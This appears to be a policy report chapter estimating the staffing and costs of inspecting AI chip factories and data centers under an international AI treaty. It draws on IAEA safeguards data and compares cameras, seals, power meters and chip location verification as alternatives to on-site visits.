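Factories could be expensive to inspect even though there are few of them. Baker's sketch includes sensors on chip-making machines and a permanent watch on factory exits, like the one kept by the American team that lived beside the Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk. Scher and Thiergart estimate that fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced AI chips. Putting a 30-person team at each of 20 plants would take 600 people, more than twice the IAEA's core group of inspectors.

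### The estimate against the 2026 counts

Baker's guess about data centers still holds for the largest sites. By the estimates given earlier, about 75 sites have at least 100,000 H100-equivalents and about 500 have at least 10,000. But Baker counts one inspection per data center, and the IAEA visits its average site a little over twice a year. At two visits a year each, 500 sites would need 1,000 inspections, about a third of Baker's figure for the IAEA. With a threshold of 1,000 H100-equivalents, 2,200 sites would need 4,400 inspections, 1.5 times the IAEA's figure. The 16,000 sites with at least 16 H100-equivalents would need 32,000 inspections, eleven times the IAEA's figure and too many to support Baker's view that the costs are roughly similar.

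The comparison of item counts depends even more on the rules. Baker's stock of 2.5 billion chips is about 80 times the roughly 30 million that companies have sold. If there were 30 million chips and a violation needed 10,000 of them for a year, inspectors would need only about 6,900 checks. But 10,000 H100s running for a year at half their peak speed would perform roughly 3 × 10²⁶ operations, about 300 times MIRI's proposed limit on training. To catch a run at MIRI's limit, which about 32 H100s could finish in a year, inspectors would need about 2 million checks. That is 13 times Baker's 165,000 nuclear items and close to the number Shavit's method gives for the same limit.

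Lost output looks less worrying. Sampling 1,000 sites separately would take about 299,000 checks a year, equal to 1 percent of the world's chips. If each check stopped 100 chips for a day, as Baker assumed, the world would lose 0.27 percent of its chip time. By comparison, a nuclear plant that stops for two days loses 0.55 percent of the year. Baker's assumption is probably too pessimistic, because an inspector who only scans a label may not need to stop any chips.

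So Baker's conclusion holds for a regime that looks for very large violations in large data centers, but not for one that covers every cluster of 16 chips or tries to catch training runs as small as MIRI's limit.

### Published figures for parts of the job

A US bill, the Chip Security Act, would require exporters of advanced AI chips to adopt security mechanisms, which might include on-site audits, legal attestations or location trackers. According to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the bill would cost the government $12 million from 2026 to 2031, and the Bureau of Industry and Security would need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees at an average of $240,000 a year. These employees would write regulations, process license applications, look for unlicensed exporters and report to Congress.

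The $12 million excludes whatever exporters would pay for the audits or trackers, because the conditions of an export license are not a mandate on companies under US budget law. The office did consider costs to firms that need no license but would have to give the government information on request. It expected those costs to stay below $214 million a year, the legal threshold for a costly mandate, because the firms would already have the information.

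In November 2026 the Senate was considering adding the act to its annual defense bill. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, one of the act's sponsors, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could implement the tracking. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, has called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Because the two sides disagree about whether the tracking would work, it will be some time before it has a firm price.

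The lowest published figure is for software that estimates a chip's location from how quickly it replies to servers in known places. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), puts the cost at less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. That doesn't include investigating the chips that fail the check.

Researchers at CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare such signals with physical inspections. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers, told Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals in any scenario. He added that the signals have serious limitations and that inspections are a useful supplement, especially for following up suspicious cases. The simulations concern smugglers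 who evade export controls, but a government trying to break a treaty could spend far more on defeating the signals.

A registry without inspections would probably be cheap too. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, proposed that exporters notify the US government of every export, re-export and change of ownership of a controlled AI chip. If handling the notices took as many people as the Chip Security Act would, the proposal would cost the government about $2.4 million a year. Companies would have to send the notices, and the government would need other evidence to tell whether they were true.

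### Treaty proposals without prices

Proposals for international agreements mostly describe costs without giving figures. Under MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, members of the executive council would pay for the regular budget according to an agreed scale. The council would begin with the United States and China, so those two would initially pay for all of it. The draft's funding article sets no amount, but the money would have to cover staff for divisions that track chips, check their use, control research and analyze information, as well as lawyers and administrators. American and Chinese inspectors would also have to be on site to approve any training run above 10²² operations.

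In their 2024 report, Scher and Thiergart briefly discuss the costs of monitoring. They write that more monitoring costs more and reduces privacy and security, but argue that the danger from AI will usually outweigh these drawbacks. They think a regime might need to watch only the 50 largest data centers if conditions develop favorably, but that it will more likely need a much wider scope. They describe the equipment for measuring chips' power use and communications as "somewhat expensive" and expect mass production to take months to years.

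One of Scher and Thiergart's feasibility ratings gives a rough idea of development costs. A mechanism rated "medium" needs some new technology that fewer than 200 experts could probably produce in a year. If each expert cost $500,000, developing each mechanism would cost at most $100 million. Scher and Thiergart call their estimates optimistic, and putting the mechanisms into use could take thousands of people. They also assume that a government might spend billions of dollars to evade detection, so a cheap system could be of little use.

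Harack and colleagues write that some agreements can rely on existing hardware while others will need "major investments" in verification infrastructure. Their plans include small data centers as well as large ones because they assume that developers will be able to spread training across many sites. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organization RAND, consider only uses of thousands of chips for several months, which leaves far fewer sites. They describe six largely independent ways to check compliance. Three of them, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence, depend on people and need little preparation. The other three use security features in chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power. Governments would probably have to manufacture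 and install the sensors and build separate computing clusters that both sides trusted. Chips that proved insecure might need replacing. At the 2025 price of an H100, replacing a million chips would cost about $31 billion, more than four times the yearly cost of the largest program of visits priced below.

Other proposals limit the number of visits. Belfield would inspect only the largest clusters, checking randomly chosen chips or racks for signs of tampering with their remote monitoring. Belfield also expects inspections to come late, since the IAEA agreed its template for them thirteen years after its founding. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests New START as a precedent. That treaty allowed each side 18 inspections a year for tightly defined tasks, such as counting warheads on missiles. At the IAEA's average cost per visit,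 18 visits would cost about 1.1 million euros. If inspectors chose at random from the 75 or so largest AI sites, each site would have about a one-in-four chance of a visit each year.

### A price from IAEA visits

The IAEA's average of about 61,000 euros per visit gives a simple way to price a whole system. Multiplying it by the number of sites and the number of visits to each produces the table below, in millions of euros a year. (The calculation uses the unrounded average, 60,587 euros.)

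| Sites | One visit | Two visits | Four visits | Twelve visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 5 | 9 | 18 | 55 |
| 300 | 18 | 36 | 73 | 218 |
| 1,000 | 61 | 121 | 242 | 727 |
| 10,000 | 606 | 1,212 | 2,423 | 7,270 |

Four visits a year is nearly twice the IAEA's average. It is a reasonable starting point for chips because they are easier to move than spent reactor fuel, and random visits catch a loan of chips only if they are frequent. An inspectorate that covered 300 sites would reach somewhat fewer than the roughly 500 that have at least 10,000 H100-equivalents. One that covered 1,000 sites would set its threshold between 1,000 and 10,000 H100-equivalents, and one that covered 10,000 sites would have to include clusters of a few dozen to a few hundred chips.

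Inspecting 1,000 sites four times a year would take 4,000 visits, 28 percent more than the IAEA made in 2023. An inspectorate that worked as the IAEA does would need about 1,080 safeguards staff, including 350 inspectors. It would need about 325 staff for 300 sites and about 10,800 for 10,000 sites, which is more than any existing inspectorate could train or supervise in the first years.

Shavit's estimates provide another check because they start from the number of chips to examine, not the number of sites. Shavit calculated that 232 inspectors could catch training runs of 10²⁵ operations in a world with about as much computing power as today's. The IAEA spends about 690,000 euros per inspector, including support staff and equipment. At that rate, 232 inspectors would cost 160 million euros. Catching runs of 10²⁴ operations would take about 2,300 inspectors and cost 1.6 billion euros.

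### What pay and resident inspectors would add

Higher salaries would change the total less than more visits would. If pay makes up 74 percent of safeguards spending, as it does of the IAEA's whole running budget, each staff member costs about 166,000 euros in pay. If the inspectorate with 1,000 sites filled a tenth of its posts, or 108, with machine-learning specialists at 500,000 euros each, the total would rise by about 36 million euros, or 15 percent. Going from four visits a year to twelve would add 485 million at the same unit cost. Only a general pay rise would have a comparable effect. Paying everyone twice the IAEA's rate would raise the total from 242 million euros to about 420 million.

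Keeping inspectors on site all year costs far more than visiting. One employee works about 1,700 hours a year, and a year has 8,760 hours, so a post that someone fills day and night takes about five people. A post for two, perhaps an American and a Chinese inspector, takes about ten. The IAEA's total safeguards spending comes to 224,000 euros per staff member. At that rate:

- 75 sites with ten residents each would take 750 people and cost 168 million euros a year.
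- 500 sites would take 5,000 people and cost 1.1 billion, about nine times as much as four visits a year to each.
- 20 chip factories with 30 residents each would take 600 people and cost 134 million.

These figures may be too low, because they assume that residents need no more support from headquarters than the IAEA's average employee. On the other hand, data centers already have guards and cameras, and inspectors might need to be there only during working hours. That would cut the number of people needed from ten to two or three.

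MIRI's draft treaty would start with something like resident inspection, since it gives inspectors continuous access to chips at every monitored site. With ten residents at each of the 16,000 places that have at least 16 H100-equivalents, the inspectorate would need 160,000 people and about 36 billion euros a year. If owners first moved their small clusters into large data centers, as MIRI proposes, there would be about 550 sites, and the annual cost would fall to 1.2 billion euros. This would save the inspectorate far more than better pay could cost it, though the owners would have to pay for the move.

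### Headquarters costs and the price of one more visit

Some costs don't depend on the number of visits, so multiplying that number by an average cost per visit can give the wrong total. Much of the IAEA's spending goes on headquarters, which it would need even if it inspected only a few hundred sites. A chip registry also needs secure computers and staff, whether inspectors make 1,000 visits or 10,000.

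Treating these costs separately gives a different picture. The IAEA's inspection divisions cost about 22,000 euros per visit, and the rest of its regular safeguards budget for 2026 is about 103 million. Suppose that a chip inspectorate had the same fixed costs and paid 22,000 euros for each visit:

| Sites, with four visits each | 61,000 euros a visit | 103 million euros plus 22,000 a visit |
|---|---|---|
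| 300 | 73 million | 129 million |
| 1,000 | 242 million | 191 million |
| 10,000 | 2.4 billion | 983 million |

The straight-line method looks too low for a small inspectorate and too high for a large one. The two methods agree at about 2,650 visits a year, which is close to the IAEA's own size, but neither is accurate for very small or very large inspectorates. A small inspectorate could do without a chemistry laboratory and might share another body's offices, so its fixed costs could be lower than the IAEA's. A very large one would have to expand its headquarters to handle far more declarations and discrepancies. For 10,000 sites, a cost between 1 and 2.4 billion euros is more plausible than either of those figures.

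Visiting neighboring data centers on the same trip could lower the cost further. The eight person-days assumed earlier for a visit include four for travel. If two inspectors visited three neighboring sites on one trip, each visit would take about five person-days. This could work in places with many large data centers, such as Texas. The IAEA has less opportunity to combine visits because it sends people to nuclear plants in dozens of countries.

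These figures leave out other things that would raise the cost. The IAEA's average includes many quick visits to places with little nuclear material, but inspecting a data center with 10,000 chips would rarely be quick. The IAEA has also built up equipment, procedures and trained staff over decades. A new inspectorate would spend about 29 million euros paying its first 350 inspectors during six months of training, before any of them visited a site. The figures also exclude a share of central administration, which would add about 47 million euros to the IAEA's own costs. One uncooperative country could also add a large cost, as Iran does for the IAEA.

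Both methods also estimate only the cost of counting chips. Inspectors making four short visits a year would learn little about how the chips were used between visits, and monitoring that use would add the cost of sensors, trusted clusters and specialists.

### The cost as a share of industry spending

Against the money that companies spend on AI chips, even the larger scenarios look small. Buyers probably took delivery of 12 to 15 million AI chips in 2026. Prices vary widely, from roughly $5,000 for one of Google's TPUs to about $31,000 for an H100 in 2025. If the average was $20,000, buyers spent $240 billion to $300 billion. That excludes buildings, power supplies and cooling, so $300 billion is a cautious figure for yearly spending on AI data centers. Counting a euro as a dollar, which slightly understates the cost, the four-visit scenarios come to these shares:

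| Scenario | Cost a year (euros) | Share of $300 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 300 sites | 73 million | 0.02% |
| 1,000 sites | 242 million | 0.08% |
| 10,000 sites | 2.4 billion | 0.8% |
| 550 consolidated sites with residents | 1.2 billion | 0.4% |

In proportion to the size of the industry, nuclear safeguards cost about as much as the second scenario. Baker's figure of 0.4 percent of world output implies that nuclear power earned about $400 billion a year, if world output is roughly $100 trillion. The IAEA spent 190 million euros on safeguards, or 0.05 percent of that revenue. The same share of $300 billion would give a chip inspectorate about 150 million euros, enough for about 2,500 visits at the IAEA's average cost. It could then visit roughly 620 sites four times a year, including every site with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents.

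Checking what the chips are doing could take a much larger share. Scher and Thiergart think governments could require operators to run a small program that screens everything a model reads and writes for forbidden uses. They think this would add less than 10 percent to the cost of running the model. If half of the $300 billion went on chips for running models, a 10 percent surcharge would be $15 billion a year, six times the cost of visiting 10,000 sites. The extra cost would probably be smaller, since AI companies already run similar filters to prevent misuse.

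Shares of industry spending are also a better guide to what the world could afford than to what governments would pay. Baker assumed that states care about proportional costs, so that a growing industry could support growing inspections. But the IAEA's member states held the safeguards budget flat in 2026, although the amount of nuclear material under safeguards was at a record. A chip inspectorate that depended on similar contributions would have to argue for each increase, however fast chip sales grew. A fall in sales would not reduce its work much, because inspectors would still have to account for the tens of millions of chips already installed.

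## Could cameras, seals and remote monitoring replace visits to data centers?

Equipment could probably replace some repeat visits to a data center, but the saving is uncertain, and a government can disconnect the equipment. Cutting visits to 1,000 sites from four a year to one would lower the annual cost of visits from about 242 million euros to 61 million. But after paying for the equipment and the headquarters staff still needed, an inspectorate could save more than 150 million euros a year or lose money.

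### What the IAEA leaves at a site

Once IAEA inspectors have counted the fuel in a store, the agency tries to avoid counting it again. If nobody has opened the store since the last visit, the old count still holds, a principle the agency calls continuity of knowledge. In 2023 the IAEA had 1,376 cameras at nuclear facilities, verified 26,000 seals and received data remotely from 165 facilities.

A seal shows inspectors whether someone has opened a container, but it can't stop them from doing so. The IAEA's older metal seals had to go back to headquarters in Vienna before anyone could tell whether they were intact. The agency says it is gradually replacing them with a type that inspectors can check on the spot. Electronic seals close a loop of optical fiber around an object and record each time someone opens the loop. By mid-2025 the agency had installed its latest electronic model at eight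 facilities in four states and had designed a wireless version.

Some storage sites hold rows of casks, the thick containers for spent reactor fuel. Instead of sealing every cask, the IAEA can install a laser curtain, which scans a defined area around the casks and detects anything that enters it. Five facilities in four countries had laser curtains by the end of 2024.

Cameras add work because inspectors have to review the images. The IAEA now has software, trained on example images, that does part of this review. By mid-2025 it had authorized the software for use at seven Canadian facilities and validated it for one in Japan, and it reports that inspectors spend substantially less time on review as a result.

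Remote transmission sends data to IAEA headquarters or a regional office, so inspectors no longer have to collect it in person and technicians notice sooner when a device is failing. The IAEA says its cameras, electronic seals and unattended sensors worked in more than 99.9 percent of uses, and that they were vital in Ukraine, where the war restricted inspectors' access.

### Has the equipment saved visits?

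Remote monitoring has not clearly reduced the number of visits. The number of facilities under remote monitoring rose by a fifth between 2018, when the American Nuclear Society counted 137, and 2023. Over the same years, in-field verifications rose by 4 percent and days in the field by 5 percent. The amount of nuclear material under safeguards grew by 11 percent, so the equipment may have kept the number of visits from rising faster. The IAEA estimated that remote monitoring saved about 277 inspector-days in 2010, equal to about 2 percent of the days its staff spent in the field in 2023.

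The agency's annual figures from 1980 to 2022 also don't show that remote monitoring reduced inspections. Years with more remote data streams had slightly more inspector-days, about 2.5 per stream, after adjusting for growth in nuclear material, facilities and agreements. The cameras probably didn't cause this increase. The agency may have installed them where its work was growing, or inspectors may have spent the time they saved on other tasks. Extra money from donors made no measurable difference either.

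Inspection effort fell most clearly as more states came under integrated safeguards, the lighter set of checks the IAEA uses after concluding that all of a state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. Each additional state was associated with about 176 fewer inspector-days a year. The actual effect can't be that large, because 69 states had integrated safeguards in 2022, and the total reduction would be about 12,000 days, close to all the time the agency spends in the field. The Additional Protocol, which a state must accept first, was associated with an increase of about the same size.

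Using equipment to reduce visits still makes sense. Under integrated safeguards, the IAEA can check spent fuel at a power reactor once a year instead of every three months, and the same cut would take data centers from four visits a year to one. But the IAEA justifies its less frequent checks by its conclusions about the state as a whole, not by its cameras, so a new chip inspectorate's equipment would have to do more than the IAEA's does.

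The pandemic also tested how far remote data could replace inspectors. The IAEA was receiving data streams from dozens of countries but kept sending inspectors, some by car across Europe and others on chartered flights. Because of quarantine, inspectors spent 2,136 extra days in the field in 2021, more than 14 percent of all field days that year.

### Seals on servers

Spent fuel can stay in its cask for decades, but technicians regularly open AI servers to replace failed chips, memory and cables. If a data center has 10,000 chips in 1,250 servers, and technicians open each server once every two years on average, they would break 625 server seals a year. At 1,000 such sites, they would break 625,000 a year, about 24 times the number of seals the IAEA verifies.

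If the repairs came at random, about 61 percent of the seals would still be intact after a year. Sealing whole racks would take fewer seals, but technicians would break them more often. With four servers to a rack, they would open each rack twice a year on average, and only about 14 percent of the seals would last the year.

Seals would do little to speed up an ordinary count, because checking a seal takes about as long as scanning a serial number. They would save more time on the slow tests for swapped chips. An inspector who picked 299 servers and spent half an hour testing one chip in each would need about 19 working days. If 61 percent of those servers had intact seals from an earlier test, the inspector could skip about 180 tests and save 11 days. But someone would have to test every server before sealing it, and the cheapest place to do that is probably the factory that assembles the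 servers.

Replacing seals would also cost a site of this size 12,500 euros a year, if each new seal cost 20 euros including the paperwork. Inspectors could not come every time a server failed, so the operator's own staff would have to fit the new seals. A dishonest operator could then take out a chip during a real repair. Inspectors would therefore have to compare the repair records with the failed parts, and operators would have to keep those parts until the next visit.

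Seals suit stored chips much better than chips in use. Judging by Epoch AI's estimates, between 4 and 8 million H100-equivalents had been sold but not installed at the end of 2025, and many of them were presumably in boxes. An inspector could count the chips in a warehouse once, seal the pallets and leave them until the owner needed the chips. The same approach would work for a cluster that a treaty required its owner to switch off.

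### Cameras at the exits

Cameras could replace some of the visits meant to catch temporary loans of chips. If an operator lent out servers for 60 days, four visits on random dates during the year would have about a 51 percent chance of catching the loan, and one visit would have a 16 percent chance. One visit plus cameras would match four visits if the cameras caught 42 percent of such loans.

Cameras at the exits could detect the removal of whole servers fairly easily, because a server with eight H100s weighs more than 100 kilograms and usually leaves by a loading dock. A single chip module fits in a backpack, so sites would also need searches or metal detectors at the staff doors. Companies might accept cameras at the exits more readily than cameras in the server halls, because inspectors would see less of the companies' work.

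The IAEA has about six cameras at each site where it uses them. At that rate, 1,000 data centers would need about 6,000 cameras, more than four times as many as the agency maintains, and a campus with ten buildings would need more than six. The average item in the IAEA's equipment registry cost about 4,700 euros. At that price, six cameras would cost about 28,000 euros, not including installation, servicing and a secure data link.

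Reviewing the pictures could cost more than the cameras. Little moves in a spent-fuel store, so any movement stands out, but a data center takes deliveries every day. If each site had 20 deliveries or departures a day, 1,000 sites would have 7.3 million a year. Software that correctly cleared 99 percent of them would leave 73,000 for people to check. At ten minutes each, checking them would take about seven people working full-time. If the software cleared only 90 percent, the checks would take about 72 people.

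An operator could also attack the equipment, for example by feeding old pictures into the cable. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) lists faster detection of breaches in unattended systems, including their cable conduits, among the abilities the agency still needs to improve. At a storage site in Brazil, the agency has approved a system that combines seals and surveillance, so that one can back up the other. A data center could also combine them by sealing its emergency exits and putting cameras on the doors staff use every day.

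### Counting chips from a distance

Operators already know where most of their chips are, because their management software reads serial numbers over the network. They could send that list to the inspectorate every day at almost no cost. They could also attach radio tags to servers and put readers at the doors, which would record a server leaving without anyone reviewing camera images. The IAEA similarly uses remote data transmission to take inventory of its own connected equipment in the field.

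Keeping such a list accurate takes effort, even for an organization that specializes in accounting. The agency has about 55,600 items in its registry and plans, among other improvements, to reduce the number that nobody has verified.

An operator's list is only a declaration, so inspectors would need to check it, which they could do by video. An inspector would send a random list of serial numbers, and a technician at the site would find and film each chip within a set time. At five minutes a chip, 299 chips would take 25 hours. If an inspector watched all of it, the labor would cost about 3,300 euros at the IAEA's spending per staff member, compared with about 22,000 for the direct cost of a visit. Three video counts a year at each of 1,000 sites would cost about 10 million euros, compared with 66 million for the visits they replaced.

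Operators could fake video counts because they hold the camera. A technician could film a copied label or a rack in another building, and software can now generate convincing video. A short time limit and seals that inspectors had placed on the racks would make cheating harder. A company would probably not risk faking a video for a few stolen chips, but a government with a secret data center could produce a good forgery. Video counts could replace some routine visits, as long as the operator knew an inspector might come in person the following week.

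### Power meters

A power meter measures a site's activity continuously, much as the IAEA's online monitor at Iran's Natanz plant measured the enrichment of uranium gas. Inspectors could compare the reading with the power that the declared chips should use. Data centers already have most of the equipment, because they meter their electricity for billing and engineering. But the inspectorate would need its own sealed meters between the power supply and the server halls, where readings would include power from backup generators.

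A 100-megawatt data center with the newest chips holds about 110,000 H100-equivalents. A power meter accurate to half a percent would have an error equal to about 550 of them. Uncertainty about how heavily the chips are being used would add a larger error. If inspectors could estimate use to within 5 percent, the operator could remove 5,500 H100-equivalents without the reading looking wrong. Checking a sample of 299 chips would be much better at finding such a loss, because counting chips avoids this measurement error.

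Power meters would be more useful for finding extra chips. If an operator declared 10,000 H100-equivalents, which need about 9 megawatts, but the site drew 20, the operator would have to explain the other 11. Meters could also show that an idle cluster had stayed idle, so they might replace most visits to sites that a treaty had closed.

Replacing chips would also complicate power monitoring. An operator could swap old chips for new ones that do twice as much computing per watt without changing the site's power use, so inspectors would need an up-to-date list of the chips to interpret the readings. An operator who had removed chips could hide the drop in power use by running heaters or increasing the load on the remaining chips. Power data could help an inspectorate choose which sites to visit, but inspectors would still need to count the chips.

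### One visit a year instead of four

Visiting 1,000 sites once a year instead of four times would save about 182 million euros at the IAEA's average cost per visit. If headquarters costs stay fixed at 103 million euros and each visit adds 22,000 euros, the saving is only 66 million.

The IAEA's spending gives a rough range for equipment costs. It plans to spend 33.7 million euros on instruments in 2026, or about 24,000 euros for each of its sites. If all of that went to the 231 sites that had cameras in 2024, each would get about 146,000 euros. The lower figure is probably too low for a data center under constant watch, and the higher one includes radiation detectors that a chip inspectorate would not need. The table shows the result in millions of euros a year.

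| 1,000 sites | At the average cost per visit | With fixed costs separate |
|---|---|---|
| Four visits a year | 242 | 191 |
| One visit a year | 61 | 125 |
| Saving before equipment | 182 | 66 |
| Saving with equipment at 24,000 euros a site | 157 | 42 |
| Saving with equipment at 146,000 euros a site | 36 | −80 |

The fixed costs already include the IAEA's regular spending on instruments, so the right-hand column includes up to 25 million euros of equipment twice. The equipment would pay for itself only if it cost less than about 66,000 euros per site each year, or perhaps 90,000 after correcting for the double counting.

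Servicing the equipment could use up much of the 66 million saved. Yearly technician visits to each site would use up a third of it if each cost as much as an inspector's visit. The IAEA serviced its equipment in Iran every three months while the recordings stayed in the country. At that rate, technicians would make more trips than the cameras eliminated. Data centers have good network connections and skilled staff, so sending recordings remotely and having local staff do repairs should keep the number of trips down. But the inspectorate would have to trust those staff not to tamper with its cameras.

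The inspectorate would also need a lot of money at the start. The IAEA's registered equipment, which includes laboratory instruments and computers, cost more than 259 million euros, or about 188,000 euros for each site under safeguards. At that rate, equipping 1,000 data centers would cost 188 million euros, roughly a year's spending on nuclear safeguards. The equipment also wears out, and the agency expects that from the late 2020s replacing it will cost more than member states have contributed in the past. Visits would be more dependable than devices for an inspectorate that relied on donors for equipment, as the IAEA partly does, because it might not be able to replace the devices.

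### What happened when Iran removed the cameras

Iran stopped carrying out its commitments under the 2015 nuclear deal in February 2021, but at first it let the IAEA's extra monitoring equipment keep running. The recordings stayed in Iran under seal, and the agency was to get them if the deal came back into force. In June, an incident at a centrifuge parts workshop in Karaj damaged some of the equipment, and the agency lost data. Inspectors could not install new cameras there until December and could not be certain that nobody had made parts in the meantime.

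In June 2022 Iran had the monitoring equipment removed. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022) lists 27 cameras, the enrichment monitor at Natanz and a flow meter at a heavy-water plant. About 40 other cameras, which Iran had to accept under its ordinary safeguards agreement, were not removed, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran to remove monitoring cameras*. The IAEA warned that it might still be able to check Iran's declarations if the equipment was reinstalled within three to four weeks, but that a longer gap would require much stricter safeguards.

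The monitoring equipment was not reinstalled. The IAEA (2025) concluded that it had lost track of how many centrifuges and centrifuge parts Iran had made, and of its heavy water and uranium ore concentrate, and that it could never restore that knowledge.

The agency later lost track of Iran's enriched uranium for a different reason. Iran has not let inspectors into the nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025. Before the attacks, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent, close to weapons grade. The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of a bomb's worth of such material within a month, according to its *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). By November 2026, the agency had been unable to verify the stockpile for 17 months.

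Satellite images could not replace inspections in Iran. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) reports that they showed regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. Iran refused the agency's request to go inside. After further attacks in February 2026, inspectors returned only to the Bushehr power plant. In November, Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed under the threat of military attack, according to the Associated Press article *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026).

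A gap in monitoring would be easier to make up for at a data center than it has been in Iran. Inspectors who returned after two months could scan a sample of 299 chips in about three working days, and would probably find out whether more than 1 percent of the center's chips were missing. They would not learn whether the operator had lent chips out and taken them back, or what the chips had computed.

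A gap in monitoring at a chip factory would be more like the loss at Iran's centrifuge workshops, because inspectors can't count chips that were never recorded. The world has fewer than 20 advanced plants. In 2026 they made enough for 12 to 15 million AI chips, an average of at least 50,000 per plant each month. If one plant had no cameras for four weeks, about that many chips could leave unrecorded. Inspectors might find some of them through the chipmaker's other records, such as purchases of silicon wafers and memory, but they would depend on the company for those records.

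An inspectorate that relied on equipment would therefore need spare inspectors. At the IAEA's ratio of inspectors to visits, 1,000 visits a year would take about 88 inspectors. If a country with 200 of the 1,000 sites disconnected its cameras but still allowed visits, returning to four visits a year at each of those sites would add 600 visits and require about 53 more inspectors. The IAEA trains new inspectors for six months, and in Iran it had only three to four weeks to restore its equipment before the gap in monitoring became too long to repair. The inspectorate would therefore have to employ the spare inspectors before any country disconnected its cameras.

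## Could features built into AI chips reduce the need for inspectors?

If every AI chip could prove its identity and rough location over the internet, an inspectorate for 1,000 data centers might need about 670 visits a year instead of 4,000. Nvidia already offers software that does part of this for its newest chips. Features that record or limit what a chip computes could save more labor, but no one has a working version yet, and they would take five to eight years to reach most of the world's chips.

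*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 ways to monitor, verify or control the use of AI hardware. It rates each as currently deployable, near-term (needing engineering but no fundamental research), requiring R&D, or speculative. Physical inspection is rated currently deployable, but none of the chip features below are.

### Timing a chip's reply

Location verification relies on the speed of light. A trusted reference server in a known place sends a chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key that its maker stored in it and sends it back, and the server measures how long this took. The signal makes the trip twice, so:

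greatest possible distance = reply time × signal speed ÷ 2

Light travels 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within one millisecond is at most 150 kilometers away, since the signal has to get there and back. Light in optical fiber travels only about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so over fiber the limit is about 100 kilometers. The chip is usually closer than that, because cables seldom run straight and the network equipment and signing take time.

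An operator can delay a chip's reply to a server but can't make it arrive sooner than physics allows, so a fast reply proves that the chip is near the server. A slow reply doesn't prove where the chip is, but it could still be useful. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* points out that a deliberate delay would probably produce a suspiciously wide range of possible locations, which would show regulators where to look. An inspectorate could require each chip to reply quickly to a server near its declared site and investigate any chip that repeatedly failed to.

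Location checks are more precise when the reference servers are close to the chip. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes tests in which 167 servers located one Nvidia GPU to within 44 kilometers, but another, which had no server nearby, only to within 270 kilometers. Researchers at CSET put the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 kilometers) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to show that a chip has moved from Malaysia to China, but not that it has moved to a secret data center in the same city.

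### How many reference servers

The number of servers depends on how precise the answer has to be. The table gives a rough count for covering all land outside Antarctica with overlapping circles, assuming that signals travel through fiber in a straight line.

| Reply time | Greatest distance | Servers needed | Cost over several years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 milliseconds | 1,000 km | about 50 | $1 million |
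| 5 milliseconds | 500 km | about 210 | $4 million |
| 1 millisecond | 100 km | about 5,200 | $104 million |

The costs in the table come from the IAPS estimate of less than $1 million for a software-only system. Ansari says that system would have "several dozen" servers. If it had 50, each would cost less than $20,000. The first row of the table therefore roughly matches the IAPS plan. At that precision, the inspectorate would learn which part of the world a chip was in, but often not which country.

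An inspectorate that knew where the data centers were would need servers only near them. Putting one beside each of the roughly 500 sites with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents would cost about $10 million in total, or $2 million a year over five years. The yearly figure is roughly the direct cost of 90 inspection visits. Three servers per site, in case one broke or the host government tampered with it, would cost $6 million a year. Sites close together could share servers, which would lower the cost.

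If all working AI chips replied to a server every day, inspectors would only have to look for the ones that had stopped replying. Without these replies, they would need about 90,000 random checks, or 935 working days, to notice 1,000 missing chips among the world's 30 million. With them, if 5 percent of chips broke down each year and operators kept the broken ones, inspectors would be sampling from 1.5 million chips and would need about 4,500 checks, or 47 working days.

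Daily signals would also detect most loans of chips to distant sites, which four random visits a year would detect only about half the time. The signals would not detect loans to neighboring sites, so cameras at the exits or surprise visits would still be useful in places with many data centers.

Engineers have already built a rudimentary version for the H100, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), and Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing its own. A firmware update could add the feature to installed chips, so it could spread much faster than new hardware. Ansari rates the software version as near-term but says a strongly tamper-resistant version still requires R&D.

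Some governments and companies may not want an international body to know exactly where their chips are. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes chips that could delay their replies to location checks, so that the timing would confirm only that they were in the permitted region. This would protect secrets, but inspectors would have to visit more often to learn which building the chips were in.

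### Proving which chip replied

A timed reply is useful only if it comes from the right chip. In attestation, a chip uses a key its maker installed at the factory to sign a statement about its identity or software. Anyone who trusts the maker's records can check the signature.

Nvidia sells GPUs that can sign measurements of their own firmware and settings, and it offers a free service, Fleet Intelligence, that checks those measurements. According to Nvidia, a small program on each server collects the signed measurements, and Nvidia's computers compare them with the values expected for that GPU model and return a pass or a fail. The check runs daily or on demand.

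Attestation would mostly replace inspectors' slow tests for swapped chips, which could take about 18,700 working days a year at 1,000 sites. A chip with a copied label could not produce the original's cryptographic signature, so the attestation service would detect the swap without a visit. Inspectors would still test a small sample by hand in case someone had copied a chip's signing key.

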